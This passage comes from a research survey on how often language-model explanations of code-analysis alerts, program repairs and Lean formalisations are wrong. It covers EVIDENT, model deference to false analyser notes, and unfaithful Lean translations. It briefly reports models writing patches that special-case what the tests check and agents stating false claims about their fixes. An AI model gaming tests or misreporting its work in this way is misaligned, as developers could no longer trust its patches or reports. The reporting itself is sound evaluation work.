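Lu and colleagues also found that the models misread code and ignored contrary evidence, such as an existing safety check, more often than they invented details such as nonexistent variables. The explanations also depended heavily on surface features. When the researchers renamed variables in 100 small test programs and added code that never runs, the models' average score for correct reasoning fell by about 27 points out of 100, even though the faults were unchanged.

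### How explaining an alert differs

In both studies the models had to find the fault as well as explain it, whereas a model explaining an alert already has a rule name and usually a path. For the cache function, an alert might flag the release of `e` on line 6 and its use on line 8, which would give the model little reason to blame line 2. When Lu and colleagues told the models which kind of fault to look for, the share of correct verdicts with a wrong root cause fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. An alert provides more than the kind of fault, so the error rates for explanations of genuine alerts may be lower still.

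Error rates may be higher for false alarms, where a path and a rule name suggest a fault that isn't there. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies models' deference to an analyser's mistaken evidence.

### Leaving the verdict to an analyser

A system called EVIDENT takes the verdict away from the model altogether. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, built it for alerts in Android device drivers. They start from a bug in an audio driver that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked. Simplified, the code is:

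```
1  if (value > 16) return error;   // value: 64 bits, set by the user
2  int n = value;                  // n: 32 bits
3  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
4      items[i] = ...;             // items has 16 places, 0 to 15
```

According to the alert, line 4 may write past the end of `items`. Line 1 limits the value to 16, which keeps `i` from exceeding 15 when the value is positive, but it doesn't reject negative values. If a user supplies −(2³² − 17), it passes the check on line 1. Line 2 then keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which makes `n` equal to 17, so the loop runs up to *i* = 16 and writes outside the array.

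Frama-C/Eva, an existing analyser for C, can catch this. It is sound, meaning the set of values it computes for a variable includes every value the variable can take (a different sense from the soundness of an explanation). If no value in the set causes the error, the error can't happen. But the set may also include values that never occur, which leads to false alarms, and a precise analysis of a whole kernel would take far too long.

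EVIDENT therefore has a model write a harness, a small program that sets up just enough of the kernel for Eva to analyse the suspicious code. It works as follows:

1. The original analyser supplies the alert, including the untrusted input, the path the data takes and the chain of function calls.
2. The model picks a function in that chain as the starting point. It looks up definitions in the kernel source and writes C code that creates the necessary objects and calls the real driver function.
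3. The model marks where numeric inputs enter, but it may not choose their values. EVIDENT lets each input take every value its type allows.
4. Software checks the harness and returns any problems to the model for repair.
5. Eva analyses the accepted harness. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if Eva rules out the reported error, and keeps it in all other cases, including when the analysis runs out of time.

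The third step matters because a model can put the same wrong assumption into code that it would otherwise put into prose. In the audio driver, it might restrict the user's value to between 0 and 16, which is the normal range. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, and EVIDENT would dismiss a real bug. The checks in the fourth step look for three mistakes that models made in practice:

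| Check | Example of a mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs keep their full range? | The model adds its own bounds check before calling the driver | Dangerous values never enter the driver |
| Does the analysis reach the suspicious operation? | The model creates an object with the wrong layout | The analysis stops early, so it finds no error at the operation |
| Does it cover the reported path? | The model leaves out a callback function | The program takes a fallback route and skips part of the path |

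Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with BugLens, an earlier filter, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both of which leave the verdict to the model. Of the 200 alerts in the test set, 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs.

| Model | Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Confirmed bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
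| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |

EVIDENT dismissed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the confirmed bugs. Accuracy alone would make it look worse than BugLens with GPT-5.5 (71% against 76.5%), but BugLens dismissed 14 of the 40 bugs. Telling Codex to be careful helped somewhat, but it still dismissed 11 bugs.

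In a further test, GPT-5.5 received the finished harnesses, Eva's results and the kernel source, and made the final decision itself. It dismissed 98 false alarms, four fewer than EVIDENT. It also dismissed four confirmed bugs that following Eva's results would have kept. In three of these cases it got C's rules for integers wrong, and in the fourth it discounted an alarm from Eva because it judged the operation safe.

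EVIDENT outputs a verdict and a harness that an engineer can inspect and run again. An English explanation of that output should claim no more than the analysis established. With GPT-5.5, 97 alerts remained after a completed analysis, and 57 of them were false alarms, so an explanation of a remaining alert should say that Eva could not rule out the error, not that it confirmed a bug. Explanations of dismissed alerts can need qualification too. In one case, Eva ruled out an error because a build option had disabled the code leading to it, so the alert was false for that build but might be real in another.

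### What the guarantee assumes

Eva's proof about the harness carries over to the driver only if every execution that triggers the bug in the driver can also happen in the harness. The three checks don't prove this. They test for particular mistakes and could miss others, such as a harness that wrongly ties two inputs together. The result also depends on EVIDENT's simplified versions of kernel functions and on the assumption that the model isn't trying to get around the checks.

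Giving inputs their full range provided most of the measured protection against dismissing real bugs. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks were in place, the system dismissed nine confirmed bugs. With full ranges and no checks, it dismissed one. The checks, when used, caught the mistake behind that dismissal.

Li and colleagues developed the checks on the same 200 alerts, though with a different model, and finalised them before the evaluation. The checks may therefore fit these drivers better than they would fit new code. One analyser reported 39 of the 40 bugs, so the test provides little evidence about bugs that other tools report. Even if the 40 bugs were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9% with no misses in the test.

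## How often are explanations of program repairs wrong?

An automated repair system takes a buggy program, usually with a failing test, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. It often also produces a rationale, a few sentences on what caused the failure and why the edits remove it. A developer can use the rationale to decide whether to accept the patch.

Researchers and repair systems normally check a patch by running the program's tests. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a Java charting library. A method duplicates a series of data points by calling a helper that copies everything from position 0 to the last position. The helper fails on an empty series, where the last position is −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5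 added a special case for empty series and kept the helper for the rest. The patch passed every test, but the developers' fix drops the helper and duplicates the whole object along with its data. The explanation "The method doesn't handle empty series" would fit the failing test but miss what the developers saw as the fault.

### Explanations that people marked by hand

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, ran three repair systems on bugs with known fixes and had people mark the resulting 1,756 explanations as correct or incorrect. Most of the bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. (They needed the labels to test MetaReJ, a program that tries to detect wrong explanations.)

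| System | Model | Explanations | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 406 (57.1%) |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B, with extra training | 614 | 434 (70.7%) |
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 377 (87.5%) |
| All three | | 1,756 | 1,217 (69.3%) |

The annotators had three to five years of experience in programming and program repair. For each explanation, they saw the buggy program, the developers' fix, the system's patch, the bug report and the failing tests. Two annotators marked each explanation independently, taking about three minutes each, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed or were unsure. Cohen's kappa for the first two was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 69% of the explanations marked incorrect, this means they agreed on roughly nine in ten.

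One of the bugs, JacksonCore-8, shows what the annotators were looking for. A method returns stored text, which may be in one segment or several. Its last lines are, in simplified form:

```
1  if (!hasSegments)
2      return currentSegment;    // may be null
3  return contentsAsArray();
```

The condition on line 1 is true when there is only one segment. Line 2 then returns that segment without checking whether it is null, Java's value for a missing object, and a program that tries to use a null value as text will crash. ReInFix identified the missing check and added it. ThinkRepair found the right line but explained the bug incorrectly. Its explanation treated returning `currentSegment` as the mistake, although `currentSegment` normally holds the correct text when there is only one segment. ThinkRepair's patch was also wrong, even though it passed all the available tests.

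In another bug, a method for generating random text didn't check whether its list of permitted characters was empty. ThinkRepair's explanation was that an "and" in a condition should be "or". It made that change, which left the real fault in place.

These rates are out of date, since CodeLlama 13B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. They may also have been higher than a developer would have seen at the time. Nguyen Tung and colleagues removed incomplete and duplicate responses but kept explanations of patches that failed their tests, and a repair system would normally discard those before anyone read them. Memorised answers probably don't distort the rates much, because ThinkRepair and ReInFix did about as badly on 103 explanations of bugs from a newer collection, built after their models' training data ended.

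### Newer models

GPT-5 seems to explain bugs better, though the evidence comes from a small set of quantum programs. In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had it repair 18 programs under four different prompts and graded 72 of its explanations by hand. GPT-5 gave the right cause in 51 of them (71%), but correctly described how to repair the bug in only 28 (39%). The second figure may be too low, because the graders compared each explanation with the developers' fix and could have marked an accurate description of a different working repair as wrong. The graders also disagreed fairly often (kappa of 0.48) before settling on a final mark.

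Two studies of pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description, are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are close in meaning to their edits. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents described individual edits precisely but were worse than people at summarising a whole pull request. Both studies rely on automatic similarity scores, which can stay high when a sentence gets one important detail wrong. A description can also match its patch and still misdiagnose the bug.

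The most recent measurement covers the reasoning that agents write down as they work, not their final explanation to the developer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, gave four open-weight models, released between December 2025 and September 2026, the same 100 tasks from real software projects. They extracted 76,537 claims from the 400 runs, about 191 per run, that could be checked against the code, the task or the documentation. A model judge with access to the original code found evidence against 11.2% of the claims. Human reviewers confirmed 86.3% of a sample of those verdicts, so at least 9.6% of the claims were false. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody looked for false claims that the judge had missed.

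About 5.5% of the agents' claims about what the task required were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about how the existing code behaves and 14.7% of claims about what a proposed fix would achieve. Few of the errors involved invented names. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had to make a program reject invalid cache settings. It wrote a `validate` method and reasoned that the program would call it when loading the settings. Both the method and the loader existed, but the loader validated only the top-level sections of the settings, so the new method never ran. A reader would have to trace the loader's code to notice the error.

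### What goes wrong in the patches

Cai and colleagues examined the patches themselves. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Defects4J bugs, along with various tests, and inspected 812 of the resulting patches by hand. They use "repair hallucination" for any patch that fails to compile, fails a test, or passes the tests but departs from what the developers intended. By that broad definition, 590 of the patches (72.7%) were hallucinations:

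| Problem | Patches | Share of the 590 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes code that did not cause the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
| Changes the right code in a fundamentally wrong way | 109 | 18.5% |
| Does not compile, usually because it uses a name that doesn't exist | 90 | 15.3% |
| Fixes only some of the affected places or cases | 52 | 8.8% |
| Tests for the wrong condition | 20 | 3.4% |
| Misuses an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
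| Adds a condition that the fix doesn't need | 14 | 2.4% |
| Special-cases whatever the tests check | 12 | 2.0% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

About 97 of the 590 patches counted as wrong (16%) passed every test, as did all 222 sound patches, so roughly three in ten of the patches that passed were wrong. Some of those may be legitimate alternatives to the developers' fix, but the figure gives a rough idea of how often a patch that passes every test is still wrong.

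The models had one attempt at each patch and could not run code or open other files. Agents now do both, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the most common problem persists. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 tasks that needed only a small patch and that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 tasks they misjudged where or how widely to change the code, often by repairing the symptom. In the plotting library Matplotlib, a figure's resolution doubled when a user saved and reloaded it on certain Macs. An agent corrected the scaling in four files of display code, whereas the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. An explanation such as "The display code applies the scaling twice" might accurately describe what the agent saw but would still send a developer to the wrong place.

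### Does better understanding go with better fixes?

Cai and colleagues tested what the models had understood by giving them tasks with answers that software can check. One task was to pick out the tests that fail because of the bug, and another was to predict which lines of the faulty functions run during those tests. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

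| Model | Failing tests, patch passed | Failing tests, patch failed | Executed lines, patch passed | Executed lines, patch failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Models that produced a passing patch usually understood the bug better, although the gap is small on executed lines. Some of the gap must come from the bugs themselves, because some bugs are easier both to understand and to fix.

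A third task suggests that understanding the code may help models repair it. In this task, the models wrote a patch and then new tests meant to expose the bug. They received the same code and failing tests as in the task on executed lines, where they had to predict those lines before writing a patch. GPT-5's patches passed for 55.9% of the bugs when it predicted the lines first, and for 46.5% when it went straight to the patch. The gain was similar for DeepSeek-R1 (48.4% against 37.3%) and small for Claude (37.0% against 35.2%). The prompts also differed in other ways, so predicting the lines first may not fully explain the gains.

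Models often misunderstood the problem even when their patches passed. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the new tests accompanying a passing patch were invalid, for instance because they didn't expose the bug or checked for the wrong output.

For current agents, diagnosing a bug seems to be harder than fixing it once it is diagnosed. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests 14 agents on finding and fixing bugs in interactive software. According to a model judge, the agents identified the root cause in 43.8% of runs, and 41.0% of runs ended with a patch that passed the test for the bug. The cumulative counting implies that every successful run also had a correct diagnosis. If so, about 94% of correct diagnoses led to a fix.

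### Does a wrong explanation mean a bad patch?

Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that an incorrect explanation is a sign that the patch doesn't fix the bug, and that developers should disregard such repairs. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), which studies how models handle their own faulty code, similarly treats successful repair as dependent on an accurate account of what is wrong. ThinkRepair's patch for the JacksonCore-8 bug fits this argument, since it passed the tests but was wrong, and its explanation revealed the misunderstanding.

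The benchmark of 1,756 explanations can't be used to measure how often this works, because it has no published labels for the patches. The annotators could also see the patch and the developers' fix, so an obviously bad patch may have led them to rate its explanation more harshly.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, come closest to a direct test. They translated 12 Java bugs into Python and had three models explain each one from different selections of evidence, such as the code, the error message and the failing test. Each explanation got one point for each of six criteria, among them naming the right problem, giving a clear chain of causes and suggesting a concrete step. The model then wrote a fix with its explanation in the prompt. These are the shares of fixes that passed the failing test when the explanation drew on three kinds of evidence:

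| Model | No explanation | After the lowest-scored quarter of explanations | After the highest-scored quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |

A poor explanation thus made a bad fix more likely, and with DeepSeek, fixes did worse after a poor explanation than after none. But about a third of the fixes that followed the worst explanations still passed, and between 11% and 42% of those that followed the best ones failed. The link between explanations and fixes may be weaker than it appears in the table, because the scores pool easy and hard bugs and each model graded its own explanations on four of the six criteria. However, the models' marks for whether an explanation named the right problem agreed with people's 82–90% of the time.

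In the agents' longer reasoning, the mere presence of a false claim says almost nothing about the patch. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied divide as follows:

| | Patch passed | Patch failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false claim | 205 | 186 |
| No false claim found | 7 | 2 |

Of the 400 patches, 391 came with a false claim. Of those 391, 47.6% failed, compared with 47.0% of all 400. Most errors did no harm. In one run, the agent assumed that a library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, then corrected itself when its own check failed. In other runs, the false claim was about code the patch didn't depend on.

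A false claim matters when the patch relies on it. Wang and colleagues traced the defects in the 188 failed patches by hand and found that 127 (68%) had a defect that came from a false claim. About one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs caused such a defect. In one task, an agent had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. It concluded that capital letters should matter ("Probably exact"). The forum's software converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

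They then replayed each failed run up to the point of submission and corrected one harmful claim at a time. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays (89%), usually with a small edit. They take this as proof that the claims caused the defects. It is good evidence, but correcting a claim also gives the agent information about what to change. They didn't test whether the same information would have helped an agent that had never made the claim. Only 21 corrections (11.5%) made the whole task pass, because other defects remained. The tests could also miss the improvement, as they did with the forum tags.

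A rationale contains far fewer claims than an agent's full reasoning, and most of them are about the cause and the fix. A false claim in a rationale is therefore probably a stronger warning than the table of runs suggests, especially if it describes the code the patch changes. A developer who finds one has good reason to inspect the patch, but not enough reason to reject it.

A correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct repair. In 61 of the 188 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim behind any defect. One agent had to move several functions into a new file. It listed them correctly, and a check of its reasoning would have found nothing wrong, but it deleted one of them from the old file and never added it to the new one, so the program's tests couldn't load.

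## What if the tool's report is itself misleading?

An explanation can match a tool's report exactly and still mislead the reader. The tool may have made a mistake, correctly checked something other than what the user meant, or checked almost nothing.

### When the analyser is wrong

Suppose line 15 of the database program logs any `id` that contains non-digit characters but doesn't reject it, and the analyser treats this line as a safeguard and reports the query as safe. A model that writes "The query is safe because line 15 rejects harmful input" has explained the report correctly, but the site is still open to attack.

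*Trusting the Tool* measures how readily models accept such mistakes. The researchers wrote an analyser for C and C++ that attaches notes to each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array. Some notes are assurances, which name a condition that holds whenever the program reaches that operation. Others are alarms, which name something the function fails to guarantee. The researchers collected 916 vulnerable functions, each paired with its patched version, and had eleven model configurations judge them with different notes attached. This produced 16,572 audits, each a judgement of one function.

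For some audits, they wrote false notes. For vulnerable functions, they replaced the alarms with a claim that the missing check exists. In one, they claimed that line 12 checks that `pps_id` is not negative, but line 12 only contains `return -1;`. For patched functions, they restored an alarm that the patch had made obsolete, or claimed that an existing check doesn't protect the operation.

Any note draws a model's attention to a particular operation, so comparing false notes with no notes would mix two effects. The researchers therefore compared them with true notes about the same operations in the same function, which leaves truth as the main difference. These are the results for the first four configurations:

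| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes | Same, false assurance | Patched functions cleared, true notes | Same, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss more vulnerabilities. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but was measured on only 29 functions. False assurances also significantly reduced detection in four of seven models tested later, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they helped some. A model told that a check is missing tends to look for it, and in a patched function it finds the check.

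Accuracy can hide deference, because a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will do so whatever the notes say. The researchers therefore also measured how far a false note pulls verdicts towards its own claim:

pull of an assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

pull of an alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

Across the seven later models, the pull averaged +0.11 for false assurances and −0.06 for false alarms, so on average a false alarm moved verdicts in the opposite direction to the alarm. Before running those models, the researchers had predicted that false assurances would have a higher pull than false alarms.

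The models' written answers follow the same pattern. DeepSeek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers about false alarms and in 28% of those about false assurances. It often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on to another part of the function. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances slightly more often than false alarms (45% against 36%).

### Getting a model to check an assurance

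When asked to test each claim against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that false assurances aren't much harder to refute, even though refuting one requires establishing that a check is absent. It seems the model mostly didn't check the claims against the code during the audits.

A preliminary experiment also suggests that reading the code was not the main difficulty. In it, deepseek-chat made 337 claims about the structure of short Python programs while working out step by step what they would print, and none was wrong. But the experiment covered only one model on small programs. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that agents misread existing code more often on real software projects, so the result probably doesn't carry over to larger code.

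Changing the instructions did little. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection when the assurances were false from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. When a line of code contradicted a note, printing that line beside the note didn't help either.

A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checks every claim against the code, and the auditing call then receives the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and detection did not fall when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could again be due to chance. However, on the original functions, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true alarms when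 it checked them this way, so the method suits assurances better than alarms.

Anyone who reads the function can refute the made-up notes. A real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot, in which case models would defer to them even more. But most of the models ran without extended reasoning and saw only one function at a time, and an agent with access to the whole program might do better. Misleading reports pose the greatest risk to explanations of dismissed alerts, because these rely on an assurance that something makes the code safe.

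### Alerts that conflict with the task

Models can also rely too much on an alert. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote Python programs while the analyser Semgrep checked the code after each line. When Semgrep raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. The prompt included an instruction to follow an alert's recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

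One set of tasks required a web server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect to it. Semgrep flags this setting as a risk. In 83 cases, Semgrep raised this alert and the program the model had written without guidance worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases. The changed server typically accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so users on other machines can't reach it.

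This is consistent with the finding that models recognize false alarms, because the Semgrep alert is accurate about the code. The server does accept outside connections, and no overlooked check makes the alert wrong. Only the task description shows that the behaviour is intended. An explanation such as "This server accepts connections from any machine, which exposes it to attack" would be faithful to the alert but could lead a developer to break a working program. To avoid this, the explanation has to reflect the program's purpose.

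The models did not follow every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program receives or builds while running, but many of the tasks required such requests. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of 73 cases. All three models were small or medium-sized, so stronger ones may better handle conflicts between an alert and the task.

A report without alerts can also mislead, because an attacker may still be able to break into the program. On another set of tasks, Lunghi and colleagues compared four ways of feeding alerts back to three models. All four significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts, for every model. A model judge that assessed security independently of the analysers confirmed a significant gain in only 2 of these 12 comparisons.

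### When Lean checks a different statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. It can't check whether that statement is what the user meant, and users often rely on a model to translate their statements into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often these translations go wrong. They had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean, without proving them. They then compiled each translation in Lean. Successful compilation shows only that the code is a well-formed statement.

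Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and test its code. Its translations compiled for 198 of the statements (87.2%). Two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each compiled translation from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if both judges gave it at least 9, which left 131 (57.7% of all the statements).

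Three human reviewers then examined the 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges' test. A majority judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. The reviewers therefore confirmed 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap between compiling and acceptance as translation errors. The judges' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections, since an expert confirmed 67 of a sample of 70.

One of the unfaithful translations concerns a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices. The textbook says that if *G* is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The Lean version has what look like the same conditions:

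- if *A* and *B* are in *G*, so is *AB*
- if *A* is in *G*, so is *A*⁻¹

The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in *G* is invertible, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. A model could correctly explain that an attempted proof fails because the statement is false, and the user might then wrongly conclude that the textbook theorem is false too.

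Lean's error messages help a model to write valid code, but not all of that code says the right thing. Here is how GPT-5.2 did on the 227 statements without tools and with Lean's feedback alone:

| | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of acceptable translations, but it also produced many more that Lean accepts even though their meaning differs from the original. LeanSide's model made the same kind of error when it changed students' mistakes until Lean accepted them.

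The gap can be even wider for research mathematics. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent on one benchmark of research-level statements produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of them, but only 11.2% matched in meaning. They also had Claude Opus 5 translate 18,747 theorems, mostly from Lean's own library, to compare its statements with the originals. The code compiled for 88.4%, and an automatic test confirmed 75.5% of the compiled statements as equivalent to the original. The test has to find a proof of equivalence within a time limit, so it may have missed some good translations.

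### When the judge is the one at fault

Newer models make far fewer translation errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, giving them one attempt per statement and no tools. The models produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model. Under the earlier interpretation, the remaining gaps of 11 to 13 points between compiled and accepted translations would be mostly translation errors.

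When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations by the two newer models that GPT-5.2 had rejected, however, they classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 rejections to errors by GPT-5.2, 11 to defective statements in the benchmark, and 7 to one or the other. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure had missed about one error in six on translations with human labels. But Lean proofs, which don't depend on any reviewer, showed that nine pairs of translations GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent, so GPT-5.2 was inconsistent about statements with the same meaning.

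Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Let *e* be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of good ones that it rejects. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = *e*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

If *m* and *f* are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, that share falls to 8%. The judge is equally good in both cases, but a better translator leaves fewer real errors to find. The number of errors the newer models still make is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

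Despite these errors, checking the translation seems worthwhile. *FaithSieve* looks for the first error in a proof written in English and gives weight to Lean's results only if a model judge finds that the Lean statement matches the original claim. It identified the first wrong step, or recognised that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. FaithSieve also breaks each proof into smaller steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

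### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument that the user wanted to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a bad proof. The statement is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The bad proof factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong: at *x* = 0 this gives −1, while *p*(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)².

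When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. "Lean has verified the proof" would be true of the Lean code, but the user's own proof is still wrong. Having a model revise its code until Lean accepts it encourages the model to fix mistakes in the argument instead of reproducing them.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in much more advanced work. OpenAI published its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time both as a paper and as Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, because it estimates a sum differently. Elsewhere, the two versions derive different bounds by different methods.

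They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Lean's check of the theorem is still valid. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check the paper's argument, because the Lean code doesn't establish that bound. OpenAI also published, in both prose and Lean, its October 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus.

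*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents Pistis, a system that translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean and is designed to follow the original arguments. One of Euclid's proofs shows that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. He assumes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece to match the shorter one and reaches a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Lean accepts either proof, but only one that follows Euclid can show whether his reasoning works.

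Pistis first splits the text into single assertions and assigns each a Lean statement, which a human expert checks. It then proves these statements in order and makes sure that each proposition Euclid cites comes before the step that relies on it. If it can't prove a step, it looks for a counterexample or a proof of the negation.

Fourteen reviewers who knew Lean and geometry compared Pistis's results with those of an earlier project, LeanEuclid, without knowing which was which. They completed 127 reviews covering 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I. The average rating for following Euclid's steps was 4.52 for Pistis and 3.68 for LeanEuclid, and reviewers preferred Pistis overall in 62.2% of comparisons. These ratings show an improvement over one earlier project, but they don't measure the share of steps that Pistis translates faithfully.

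The stricter method also exposed faults in the text. In the first three books, Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps, mostly unjustified assumptions. Two were wrong citations in the English edition, such as citing a proposition about cutting an angle in half where the argument cuts a line in half. A system free to choose its own proof could have used the right proposition and left the mistake unnoticed.

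### Is it easier to translate Lean into English?

Explanations of proof states mostly go from Lean to English. Jana and colleagues call this direction far more reliable than the reverse, although they acknowledge that the English may omit things or change the original meaning. The claim is plausible, because Lean code has one exact meaning and English often doesn't. A model translating into Lean also has to choose among definitions and satisfy the compiler, and both can make the translation less faithful to the source.

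LeanSide supports the claim for individual statements, since nearly all of its unfaithful translations were from English into Lean, though its explanations of Lean's errors were weaker. Whole proofs may also translate well. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) had models translate each step of a formal proof into English and then summarise the steps in stages, and they describe the results as highly readable and accurate. However, some of their formal proofs came from textbook proofs, so a natural English version already existed. A proof that a machine has found on its own may have no such version, and any summary leaves something out.

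A bigger problem is that nothing checks the English translation. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a paper on rule-based translation, points out that a proof checker can test the output when the target is a formal language. The checker misses changes of meaning, as the matrix example shows, but it catches invented names and invalid steps. Translation rules that cover the whole formal language could provide more control over the English, though earlier rule-based systems tended to produce stiff prose.

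The matrix example also shows how translation into English can hide an error. Someone might test the Lean statement by having a model translate it back. The most natural reading of the code is "A nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity". This is almost exactly what the textbook says, so the user concludes that the Lean statement is right. A faithful translation would add that the code counts the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that has none. This is easy to miss. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave the Lean statement 10 out of 10.

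Translation into English seems easier for an ordinary statement, but it isn't a dependable check. Bastounis and colleagues make the same point about proofs, saying that a back-translation helps only if someone establishes that it is faithful to the Lean code and that its reasoning matches the original argument.

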